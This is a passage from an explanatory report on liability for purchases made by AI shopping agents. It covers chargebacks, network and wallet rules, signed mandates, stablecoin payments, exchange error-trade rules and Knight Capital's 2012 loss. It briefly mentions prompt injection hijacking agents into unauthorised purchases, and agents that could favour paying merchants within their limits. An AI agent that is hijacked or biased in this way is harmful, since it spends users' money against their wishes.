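4. The issuer reads the evidence and either gives way, in which case the user owes the $1,040 again, or presses the claim.
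5. If neither side gives way, the network decides. The losing side pays a fee of several hundred dollars, so few banks go this far over a small purchase.

The category determines who can bear the loss. In a fraud claim, this depends on who should have checked the buyer's identity. An online merchant normally bears the loss, but it can shift the risk to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, a system through which the issuer checks the cardholder's identity during checkout. The issuer then bears the loss if it approves an impostor.

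If a user correctly claims that goods were not as described, the merchant bears the loss, because it wrote the description and shipped the goods. This is true even if the issuer verified the buyer's identity perfectly. The user generally has to return the goods or at least try to.

| What the user claims | Who bears the loss if the claim succeeds |
|---|---|
| Fraud in an online purchase without 3-D Secure | The merchant |
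| Fraud in an online purchase that passed 3-D Secure | The issuer |
| Goods faulty or not as described | The merchant |
| The agent chose the wrong item or quantity | No category covers this, so the user keeps the loss |

The cartridge order isn't fraud, because the user's agent placed it with a card the user supplied. The goods also count as matching their description, because the network compares what arrived with what the merchant offered, not with what the user told the agent.

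An issuer might file the claim under one of these categories anyway, and would win if the merchant didn't reply in time. Many merchants don't contest small claims because doing so costs more in staff time than the sale was worth. So a user who wrongly reports fraud may be more likely to get the money back than one who describes the mistake honestly, at the expense of a merchant that filled the order correctly.

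### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents

Card networks divide payments into those the cardholder makes while present and those a merchant takes later with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a subscription renewal. FBT Gibbons explains why an agent's purchase fits neither type well. For the later payments, the merchant has to refer back to an original payment that the cardholder authenticated, and no such payment exists if the agent chose a shop the user has never bought from.

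Treating the user as present causes a different problem, because 3-D Secure checks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm and a familiar device. An agent running in a data centre shows none of these, so the issuer asks for extra proof, often a code sent by text message. The agent may be unable to receive the code, in which case the checkout fails. A merchant that skips the check to save the sale takes on the fraud risk.

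Visa was the first of the two to write agents into its rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April. According to FBT Gibbons, the framework requires agent payments to use a token issued for the purpose and identity checks that follow the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, the network's system for such payments. Visa stores the user's instruction to the agent, and the user confirms that instruction with a passkey, a digital key on their phone or computer. The developer's software then requests payment credentials for a particular purchase.

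Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* has the agent attach cryptographic signatures to its messages so that a merchant can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. FBT Gibbons describes three signatures, which identify the agent, link it to a customer and protect the payment details. The firm also says the protocol blocks spending beyond the limits the user set.

FBT Gibbons regards the April text as an express rule for deciding Visa cases. But the provisions the firm describes cover identity and tokens. A properly identified agent with a valid token can still buy 26 cartridges if the mandate doesn't limit the quantity or total.

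The October 2026 edition reportedly goes further, with Rule 4.1.23.10 making the cardholder responsible for the acts of a registered agent provider, which would usually be the developer. On that reading, an agent's mistake would count as the user's own, and the user would have to seek recourse from the developer.

Such a rule could not directly take away a consumer's statutory rights, because Visa's rules govern the financial institutions in its system, not cardholders. It would mainly affect the issuer. If the network treats the agent's purchase as the cardholder's, the issuer can't pass the loss to the merchant as fraud and must fund any refund to the user itself. Issuers would have a reason to refuse doubtful claims they might once have passed on to the merchant.

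The rule would be hardest to apply to prompt injection. A hijacked agent still belongs to a registered provider, so a broad reading of "acts" would make the user responsible even for an attacker's purchase. If a court found that purchase unauthorised, the legal caps on the user's liability would still apply, and the issuer could have to cover the loss with no chargeback available.

Mastercard has been less explicit. FBT Gibbons found that in April its public transaction rules did not mention agents, and the company was handling them through products such as Agent Pay and its agentic tokens. A dispute over an agent's Mastercard purchase therefore depended on older rules about stored cards, authentication and chargebacks. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that by September both networks had released tools for managing agent risk and were working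 with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Identifying whose agent placed an order helps to catch impostors, but it does not address the cartridge example, where the user never doubted whose agent it was.

### American Express's promise to cover agent error

In April 2026 American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the first commitment of its kind in the industry. "In the future", it will protect eligible customers from charges that result from an agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main conditions:

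- The user pays with a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The developer has registered the agent and connected it to the company's developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the user wanted to buy, which the user has authenticated.
- The purchase departs from that record.
- The user has first started a return with the merchant, if a return is possible.

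The protection covers the full price and other reasonable costs that follow directly from the error. If the record showed one cartridge, the user could return the other 25 and claim the $180 return cost. For the non-refundable flights in Wagman's example, the user could claim up to the whole fare if the record gave the right weekend.

The claim could also fail if the record contained only "ink cartridge, maximum unit price $40", because the order for 26 cartridges would not depart from it. American Express may also reject claims that depend on subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" product. This exclusion is understandable because nobody could verify such a claim, but people often delegate shopping because they want the agent to judge which product is best.

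American Express's promise to cover agent error may not be in force yet, and the company does not appear to have announced a start date. In its published terms, it described the protection as still to come, with full conditions to follow. It also had not finished the specifications for registering agents, and every claim requires a registered agent. On 4 December, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported that the company's cards keep their usual benefits and protections in the wallet, but did not mention cover for agent error.

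The terms also don't specify who would finally pay. American Express is usually the issuer, the network and the merchant's bank, so it could absorb the refund, take it from the merchant, or recover it from the developer under the registration agreement. It expects its better records to reduce disputes and chargebacks for merchants, which is plausible for false fraud claims. But an ink merchant that shipped exactly what the agent ordered would want to know, before accepting such payments, whether it might have to fund the refund.

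Other banks have made no such promise. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank told customers in November that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. A bank's terms can't remove consumers' federal rights over unauthorised transfers, so the notice matters most for ordinary agent errors, where those rights are weakest. At a banking conference the same month, according to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney said instead that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

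### What the wallets refund

OpenAI leaves most problems with ChatGPT Wallet purchases to the merchant and the issuer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that merchants keep control of delivery, returns and customer service, and that users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. OpenAI does not appear to have offered to refund users for an agent's mistakes.

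The wallet's approval step makes a dispute harder for the user to win because it records that they approved "26" and "$1,040". Even American Express's protection might not help, because the approved basket could count as the authenticated record of what the user wanted. That protection would help users much more once they stopped approving each purchase.

The terms for agent purchases on Link, Stripe's wallet, explicitly make the user responsible when the agent "selects a different product, merchant, or option than you intended". Link refers such complaints to the company behind the agent. A user whose agent ordered 26 cartridges by mistake would get nothing from Link itself.

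Link may refund a user when something went wrong with the payment itself. The charge must be a duplicate, fraudulent, made after the user disconnected the agent, or made without the user's biometric approval. The user must first try to resolve the problem with the merchant, then apply to Link within 120 days. Link refunds at most $500 per transaction, so it would return less than half of a duplicate $1,040 charge. The user could dispute the duplicate with the issuer instead, but Link won't review a charge that is already in dispute with a bank.

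All of these exceptions involve facts recorded in a payment log. Link does not have the order details, so it cannot directly tell whether an agent chose the right product. It asks users to send any relevant chat logs or screenshots with their claim.

### What a signed mandate can prove

Payment companies hope better records will make these disputes easier to settle. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two main documents. An Intent Mandate sets out what the user wants and the limits on the purchase, and a Cart Mandate lists the items and the price. If the user is present, they sign the final cart. If they want the agent to buy later without asking, they sign the Intent Mandate in advance, and the agent must find a cart that fits it.

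A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The user's device combines the exact text of the mandate with a secret key to produce a code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to that text. If somebody later changes "1 cartridge" to "26 cartridges", the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone used a particular key to sign the text and that nobody has altered it since.

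Signed mandates would settle some disputes quickly. If the mandate records one cartridge and the cart contains 26, the agent has exceeded its limits. If a merchant adds a charge after the user has signed the cart, the final charge won't match the signed cart. FBT Gibbons adds that signed mandates help against prompt injection that tries to change the agent's instructions on their way to the merchant.

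But a signature can't show that the user read the text or that the text matched their request. If the user in the cartridge example signs the mandate without noticing the missing quantity, the signature makes their position worse, because the merchant and the issuer can both prove that the user approved the wording. Without the signature, the user could have argued that they never agreed to those terms.

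A signature also can't show that the agent made a good choice within its limits. Wagman adds that it can't rule out outside incentives. OpenAI takes no share of wallet purchases at launch, but a developer that later earned money from merchants could favour them without breaching any signed limit.

She proposes mandates that also record the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept, and when the agent must stop and ask. An instruction such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" would have caught the flights for the wrong weekend before the family lost the fare. It works because software can check whether a fare is refundable. Software can't check "somewhere nice near the beach" in the same way, even if the user has signed it securely, because what counts as nice is a matter of opinion.

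Narrower payment tokens have the same limitation. According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol from Stripe and OpenAI issues a token that works only for one merchant and one basket total. A thief could do little with it, but if the basket already contains 26 cartridges, the token will authorize the full $1,040 payment.

### When American merchants had to accept chip cards or pay

Wagman cites the move to chip cards as an example of an industry deciding in advance who bears a loss. Before October 2015, American issuers generally paid when a thief copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy.

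If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and spent $500 at a shop whose terminal could read only stripes, the merchant's bank bore the loss and normally passed it on to the merchant. The issuer paid if the card had no chip, or if both the card and the terminal supported chips. Petrol stations got several extensions, the last until April 2021, because replacing the card readers in fuel pumps was slow and expensive.

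By Visa's count, the number of American merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in mid-2019. At merchants that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% over roughly the same period. Some counterfeiters probably moved to merchants that had not upgraded, so the 87% figure overstates the overall fall in counterfeiting.

Many of them also moved online, where a chip doesn't help because the buyer only types in a number. The Federal Reserve estimates that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total went up. The new rule can't explain all of the rise in remote fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway, but it did not reduce overall card fraud in its first full year.

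The rule was easy to apply because the payment record showed whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read one, so nobody had to judge how careful the merchant had been. A network could do something similar for agents by charging the loss to a developer that failed to send a signed mandate, or to an issuer that ignored a limit it had agreed to enforce. Such a rule would not cover the misread cartridge request, because every record would look complete.

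A stricter card rule could also push agent payments to other methods, much as chip cards pushed fraud online. A developer that had to pay for errors on card purchases might prefer a payment method with no way to charge it for them.

### Stablecoin payments and x402

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed a protocol called x402 that lets software pay with stablecoins such as USDC, which are tokens pegged to a currency. When an agent requests a company report, for example, the website replies with a price and the code "402 Payment Required", which web standards had long reserved but hardly anyone used. The agent signs a payment, which settles on a blockchain almost at once, and the website delivers the report.

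An x402 payment has no issuer between buyer and seller and no chargeback, so only the seller can return the money. FBT Gibbons warns that a user whose agent pays this way loses all the dispute rights a card would have given them. A double charge like those in the *Agent Money Benchmark* is one of the easier card disputes to win.

Many of these purchases cost a fraction of a cent, and a merchant's fee for a single chargeback can be $15 or more. Final payments are practical at that scale because a seller of $0.001 data could not afford card-style disputes. That reasoning doesn't apply to a $1,040 order of ink, but the protocol makes that payment final too.

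Stablecoin issuers can often freeze tokens, and some can cancel them and issue replacements. They normally do this only in response to a court order or a request from the police or another authority, as FBT Gibbons notes. Customers have no standard right to demand either. The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of 2025, covers reserves and redemption but creates no dispute procedure like the one for bank transfers. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some stablecoin payments, but it withdrew the proposal in May.

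Developers have tried to build reversal into the tokens themselves. In 2022 Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed tokens that a panel of judges could freeze shortly after a suspected theft and later return to the victim. The design works only within a short period because it has to trace tokens the thief has already passed on, perhaps to people who knew nothing of the theft. It is also meant for theft, so it doesn't address the case of the ink merchant, who stole nothing.

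Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, published a design in 2025 that is closer to a chargeback. A program on the blockchain holds the buyer's money for an agreed time. During that time, an arbiter can release it to the seller or return it to the buyer, but can't send it anywhere else. An ink merchant using this system would have to wait for its money on every order, including the correct ones. To decide whether the user should get $1,000 back, the arbiter would still need a reliable record of the user's request.

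## How exchanges decide whether a mistaken trade stands

Stock and futures exchanges can reverse a mistaken trade without a reliable record of what the trader wanted. Their officials mainly compare the trade's price with the market price just before it. If the two prices are close, the trade stands, however careless the mistake. If they are far enough apart, the exchange cancels the trade or changes its price, often within an hour.

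### Why exchanges test the price

A shop can ask a customer who returns something what went wrong, but the buyer and seller on an exchange usually don't know each other, and their computers may have traded in a fraction of a second. Prices also move constantly, so a trader who could cancel a trade by claiming it was a mistake could easily avoid losses.

Suppose an exchange cancelled any trade that the buyer called a mistake. A trader could buy 1,000 shares at $40, keep them if the price rose to $42, and claim to have pressed the wrong key if it fell to $38, leaving the seller with the $2,000 loss. Sellers would soon charge everyone more to cover this risk. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2006), Nasdaq warned brokers that asserting a mistake might not be enough, and said that officials looked primarily at the price.

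Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) defines an error as an obvious mistake in any term, including the price, the number of shares or the choice of security. But its numerical test for share trades covers only the price. If a trader means to buy 1,000 shares and buys 10,000 at the market price, Nasdaq will not undo the trade, even though the mistake is obvious.

That trader can usually correct the mistake by selling. If the best available buyer offers two cents less than the trader paid, selling the extra 9,000 shares costs $180 plus fees. Returning the 25 unwanted ink cartridges also cost $180, but those were worth only $1,000, while the shares are worth $360,000. Exchanges can be strict about quantity because their customers can resell so cheaply.

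An order for far too large a quantity tends to move the price anyway. *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation report from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, describes a London dealer who entered orders worth nearly £300 million in 2001, apparently intending about £3 million. The FTSE 100 index of leading shares fell by almost 2.5%. A fall of that size in a single share would still be too small to get a trade cancelled under today's American rules.

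### The American rule for shares

American stock exchanges cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous". FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, applies a similar rule to trades made away from an exchange. Officials compare the price of the disputed trade with a reference price, normally that of the last sale reported anywhere in the American market before it. The trade is clearly erroneous if the two prices differ by at least the percentage shown below. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets these percentages, and Nasdaq uses the same ones.

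| Reference price or event | Normal hours, if the trade is open to review | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| One event affecting 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| One event affecting 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Exchanges widen the band to 30% in the largest events because there may be so many trades that traders need to know immediately which ones are final. Trades within the band stand, so Knight Capital, a broker whose faulty software flooded the market in 2012, had to keep most of its unwanted trades.

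Suppose it is 5 p.m., an hour after normal trading ended, and few sellers are left. A share last sold for $40, and the band is 10%, or $4. Two traders each want 1,000 shares at about $40, but both mistype the highest price they will pay.

- The first trader pays $43.99 a share, which is 9.975% above the reference price. The trade stands, and the trader has paid $3,990 too much.
- The second pays $44.00, exactly 10% above. Nasdaq cancels the trade, and the trader loses nothing.

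This assumes that nothing unusual has happened, such as news about the company, which officials may consider. The trader who made the slightly worse mistake ends up $3,990 better off. A seller hoping to profit from other people's typing errors would also know to ask for $43.99.

#### Deadlines and appeals

Only a Nasdaq member, typically a broker, can ask for a review, so an ordinary investor has to go through their broker. The broker must file a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade. Nasdaq may accept complaints for up to an hour after the trade in extreme cases, such as when the price differs from the reference price by more than three times the band. In the example, that would mean paying more than $52.

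An official usually decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and must do so before normal trading starts the next day. A broker can make two unsuccessful complaints a month for free, then pays $250 for each further one. The fee discourages speculative claims without penalising a broker for an occasional doubtful one.

The losing side can generally appeal, but FINRA does not allow appeals against rulings it makes jointly with an exchange. These rulings can cover thousands of linked trades, and reopening one trade could leave traders unsure about the rest.

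#### Price limits

The rule now applies mainly before 9.30 a.m. and after 4 p.m. Between those hours, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down prevents most shares from trading outside a moving range around their recent price, so most badly mispriced trades never happen. In a 2022 Federal Register notice, the exchange NYSE Arca gave this overlap as its reason for cutting back daytime reviews. MIAX Pearl (2022), another exchange, notes that when the system was first proposed, two commenters asked for trades within the limits to be presumed final. The exchanges did not change their rules then but have now largely done so.

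Exchanges still need to review trades when the price limits fail. In 2023 a fault made the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) skip the opening auctions for more than 250 securities, and some traded before their price limits were in place. Bloomberg's *NYSE Says Certain Orders Will Be Canceled After System Issue* (2023) reports that the exchange said it would cancel the trades made too far from the reference price.

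### The cancellations of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered soon afterwards, according to a preliminary report by staff of two federal regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010). During this "flash crash", buyers disappeared from parts of the market. Some orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that professional dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that some trades took place at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

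After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from their 2.40 p.m. levels. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but many more trades at very low prices stood.

Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2.40 p.m. and again by the end of the day. The exchanges cancelled sales below $16, so an investor who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 a share. Neither could have known the cutoff when selling, because the exchanges set it afterwards.

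The cancellations could also hurt firms that had kept buying when others stopped. Suppose a dealer bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 during the crash and sold them a few minutes later at $30, for a profit of $15,000. The exchange cancels the purchase, which was 62.5% below the 2:40 p.m. price of $40, but not the sale, which was only 25% below. The dealer now has to deliver 1,000 shares it doesn't own. Buying them at $39 costs $39,000, but it sold them for only $30,000, so it loses $9,000.

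FOW reports that trading firms feared being caught this way. The regulators' final report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash*, found that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled can make firms less willing to keep trading. So cancelling trades to protect people who sell in a panic can leave them with fewer buyers.

The exchanges responded by making the rules more definite. In June 2010, NYSE proposed a new provision for events affecting 20 or more securities, which it set out in the Federal Register. That year it also deleted wording that let officials weigh all relevant factors on a "case by case basis".

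A fixed 30% band removes much of the uncertainty, though officials can still choose which moment's price to use as the reference. It doesn't fully protect the dealer in the example, because under this rule the exchange would still cancel the purchase at $15 and leave the sale at $30 in place. A cautious dealer would therefore avoid buying at $28 or below, the prices at which sellers most need a buyer.

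### Changing the price instead of cancelling

Options exchanges usually keep a mistaken trade and correct its price. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, often 100 shares, at a fixed price by a certain date. Dealers who sell options commonly buy or sell the underlying shares at once to limit their risk. If the exchange cancelled the option trade, the dealer would still be left with the share trade, so correcting the price avoids this problem.

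Officials compare the trade with a "theoretical price". For a mistaken purchase, this is normally the lowest price at which anyone in the national market was offering to sell just before the trade. Suppose an investor buys ten contracts, covering 1,000 shares, at $4.00 a share when the theoretical price is $2.10. The exchange adjusts the price to the theoretical price plus a set margin. If the margin is $0.15, the investor pays $2.25 a share and gets back $1,750, but has still paid $150 more in total than at the theoretical price.

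Cboe, a large options exchange, defended this margin in a Federal Register notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022). It argued that always adjusting trades to the theoretical price would give traders too little reason to maintain controls against errors. Like the excess on an insurance policy, the margin leaves part of the loss with the trader who made the error.

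#### Different treatment for retail customers

Until 2022, options exchanges generally adjusted mistaken trades between professionals but cancelled those involving customers, a category that includes most retail investors. When Cboe adopted this distinction in 2015, it reasoned that customers might not be watching the market, might have little money in their accounts and were less likely to have made other trades that depended on the first. Adjustment could leave them with a position at a price they had not expected to pay.

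MIAX (2022) announced that from 1 July 2022 all the options exchanges would adjust customers' trades too, unless the adjusted price would be worse than the customer's limit price, which is the worst price they have said they will accept. If the seller in the example were a customer who had refused to take less than $3.50, the exchange would cancel the trade rather than make them sell at $2.25.

Cboe argued that customers had become more sophisticated, citing a rise in their average daily volume from about 12 million contracts in 2015 to 35 million in 2021. This is weak evidence, since people can trade more without understanding options any better. Cboe argued more convincingly that, under the old rule, a customer who asked for a review could lose the trade altogether and then find that the market had moved before they could replace it.

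#### CME's rule 588

CME, the Chicago exchange for futures (agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date), goes further by making the party at fault compensate others. Under rule 588 in CME's *Trading Qualifications and Practices*, a trader who wants a review must telephone the exchange within eight minutes of the trade. Staff estimate the fair market price when the trade happened and check whether the trade was within a "non-reviewable range" on either side of it, often called a "no-bust" or "no-cancellation" range in older rules.

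A trade within the range stands. The two sides can't cancel it under the rule even if both want to, and the trader who made the mistake can't claim the loss from the other side in arbitration. CME Group explained that such claims would undermine certainty about trades. The BrokerTec Futures Exchange took the same approach in an old bulletin and added that officials would not consider quantity errors at all.

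If the price is outside the range, CME normally moves it to the edge of the range. Suppose the fair price is $100, the range is $5 and a trader mistakenly buys at $112. CME changes the price to $105. A buyer who paid $104.99 would get no adjustment but would have paid only a cent less. Under this method, the two buyers of the $40 share with a $4 band would pay $43.99 and $44.00, so the second would no longer gain from making a bigger mistake.

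CME Group's *Trade Cancellations and Price Adjustments on CME Globex* says CME made price adjustment its main remedy so that the innocent party would be less likely to end up with an unwanted position. CME can still cancel trades when several parties, prices or contracts are involved.

An adjustment can still harm the innocent side. Suppose the seller in the example quickly bought the contract back at $108, expecting a $4 profit. After the adjustment, it has sold at $105 and bought at $108, for a loss of $3. The seller can claim the $3 from the mistaken buyer, unless it could reasonably have avoided the loss. It has five business days to file the claim. If the buyer denies responsibility, an arbitrator decides the claim. The buyer also pays CME a $1,000 fee. FINRA's rule for shares doesn't require the mistaken party to compensate the other side for such losses.

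CME treats errors by its own systems differently. If a fault at the exchange creates an order that nobody authorised, or changes the quantity or price of a real one, staff can cancel the resulting trade even if its price was normal. CME may also choose to cover direct losses from such "phantom orders", up to $5 million a month in total. In these cases staff do compare the trade with what the trader asked for, which is possible because traders submit orders in a fixed format with separate fields for quantity and price.

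### The case for certainty and the case for relief

IOSCO sees error rules as a choice between two aims that can conflict: letting traders rely on completed trades, and removing false prices from the market before they do more damage.

Certainty matters because a completed trade is often the basis for the next one. The dealer in the flash crash sold shares because it thought it had bought them. IOSCO adds that some exchanges may refuse to cancel mistaken trades to encourage care. If a firm knows it will bear the cost of a typing error, it has a reason to install software that flags unusually large orders. Clear rules also let firms estimate the risk of cancellation and include it in their prices.

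IOSCO's concern is that other people act on a false price, so the case for relief has little to do with sympathy for the person who made the mistake. A false price can trigger automatic sell orders, which push the price down further and trigger more orders. It can also distort the valuation of investment funds, or lead brokers to demand more money from customers who have borrowed to trade. In July 2003, such a chain of orders caused a sharp fall in one of CME's share-index futures, and the exchange cancelled about 600 trades.

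In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-time market monitoring* requires futures exchanges to be able to cancel or adjust trades when an error disrupts the market, under clear, fair and public standards. It does not require them to help a trader whose mistake affects nobody else.

Price ranges are a reasonable compromise between the two aims because the prices most likely to mislead others are also the ones an innocent trader has least reason to trust. *FIA issues best-practice error trade recommendations* reports that the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, recommended price limits to stop errors before they become trades, and a range within which even mistaken trades would be final.

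But a price range is a poor test of who deserves help. A small investor who overpays by 9% may suffer far more than a bank that overpays by 11%, yet only the bank gets relief. Some markets therefore also consider the cause of the error. ICMA's *ERCC Recommendations Error trade cancellation*, guidance for the market in short-term loans secured on bonds, would allow cancellation only for a mistake in carrying out a trade, such as typing too many zeroes, not for a poor trading decision. Under the guidance, the error should also be large enough to matter financially. This test comes closer to separating agent error from regret, but someone has to examine each claim.

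### What carries over to ordinary purchases

A price test would not help the user with 26 ink cartridges, because the agent paid the normal market price of $40 for each one. The flights for the wrong weekend in Wagman's example may also have been fairly priced. In both cases the agent bought the wrong thing or the wrong amount. Exchanges generally leave traders to fix such mistakes by reselling, but a family can't resell a non-refundable airline ticket in a few seconds for nearly what it paid.

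Most goods also lack a reliable reference price. Shares of the same class in a company are interchangeable, so a recent sale of one shows what the others are worth. But two shops may sell the same cartridge with different delivery times and return policies, and a hotel room can cost twice as much on a Saturday as on a Sunday. Used goods and building work are even harder to compare.

The test would work better for a standard product at an absurd price. If ten shops sell a cartridge for between $36 and $44 and an agent pays $300, software could identify the error without knowing what the user asked for. B2C2 sold ether for about 250 times the market price, which would have been far outside any of the exchanges' bands. A valid rule of this kind could have settled that dispute without an inquiry into what the programmer knew.

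The exchanges' short deadlines are harder to copy for purchases by AI agents. A trading firm can complain within eight or 30 minutes because its systems record each trade immediately, whereas a user may not learn of a mistake until the parcel arrives. But the developer's software could check an order within minutes, while it is still cheap to cancel.

CME's principle that the party at fault pays for the harm caused by a correction would transfer well to purchases by AI agents. If the merchant took back the 25 spare cartridges, the side that made the mistake would pay the merchant the $180 cost of the return. The user and the developer would then have to settle which of them should pay. This is simpler at CME because every connection to its electronic market needs a guarantee from a clearing member, a firm that accepts financial responsibility for everything sent through it. A merchant receiving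 an order from an AI agent usually has no such guarantee.

The shopping software's mistake could also be compared to a phantom order. The software changed "one cartridge" into an order with no limit on quantity, much as a faulty exchange might change the quantity in a trader's order. If the developer counts as part of the payment system, there is a good argument for cancelling the purchase even though the price was normal. If the agent is the user's own equipment, the mistake is closer to one made by a trading firm's faulty program, and an exchange would hold the firm to any trades that program made at normal prices.

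## Knight Capital and three other costly mistakes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. Exchanges cancelled few of the trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A year later Goldman Sachs made a mistake that could have cost about as much, but exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades and Goldman lost about $38 million. Mistakes by Mizuho Securities in 2005 and Citibank in 2020 ended in court. In all four cases, who bore the loss depended more on the kind of mistake than on how careless the firm had been.

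### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, much of it for other brokers' customers. The trouble began with code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the SEC, the American markets regulator, penalised the firm.

Knight's order router took each customer order and sent it to the market as a series of smaller orders. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to tell when an order was complete and stop. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

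In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight replaced the old code on every server. A technician updated only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

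From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer ordered 500 shares, that server would buy them and then keep buying, because it received no signal that the order was complete. The customer would get 500 shares and Knight would be left with the rest.

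Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which switched on Power Peg there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

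The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported that Knight's orders had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and that the firm then appeared to have sold the overvalued shares back at lower prices. The final loss was about 7% of Knight's combined positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, gave the company's later figure of $461.1 million, plus a $143 million charge for the damage to its brand and competitive position.

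### Why most of the trades stood

That afternoon the New York Stock Exchange said it would cancel trades in six stocks, according to the Daily Maverick. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and jumped above $14. The fault had affected so many stocks that the 30% band applied, and most prices moved much less than that. Abercrombie & Fitch, for example, rose about 9%, from $33.80 to $36.75.

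Knight wanted more of its trades cancelled, but the SEC refused to go beyond the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial...* (2012). Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as saying Knight needed to be able to bear those costs itself.

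Her argument is strongest for investors who had relied on their trades, such as by spending the proceeds on other shares. It is weaker for someone who sold Abercrombie shares to Knight at $36.75 and could have bought them back at $33.80 once the price fell back, because cancelling that sale would have taken away only a windfall. But the SEC found that Knight's orders also gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have received. Cancelling Knight's trades would not have helped someone who had bought overpriced shares from another seller.

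Knight nearly failed. Knight Capital Group (2012) said that the loss had badly depleted its capital and that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it. Within a week, investors led by the investment bank Jefferies provided $400 million in exchange for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or roughly $1.50 per share. Knight's shares had closed at $2.58 the day after the fault, down 63% from the previous day. The rescue therefore kept the firm open largely at its existing shareholders' expense. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

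### The market access rule

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for breaking the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) and some rules on short selling, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It was the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade with their own money, act for customers or let customers trade through their connection. The broker must limit the total credit or capital at risk, for each customer and for the whole firm. Its systems must block orders that would exceed those limits, that have an abnormal price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

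The controls must act before an order leaves the firm, because once an order has traded, the other side may be entitled to keep the result. Knight checked orders before they reached its router, but had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault almost immediately, because the router was turning a few hundred customer orders into millions of orders.

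Knight had also set a $2 million ceiling on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the ceiling was only an instruction, like the budgets in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues. No software blocked new orders to enforce it. By the end, Knight's combined positions were more than 3,000 times the ceiling. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

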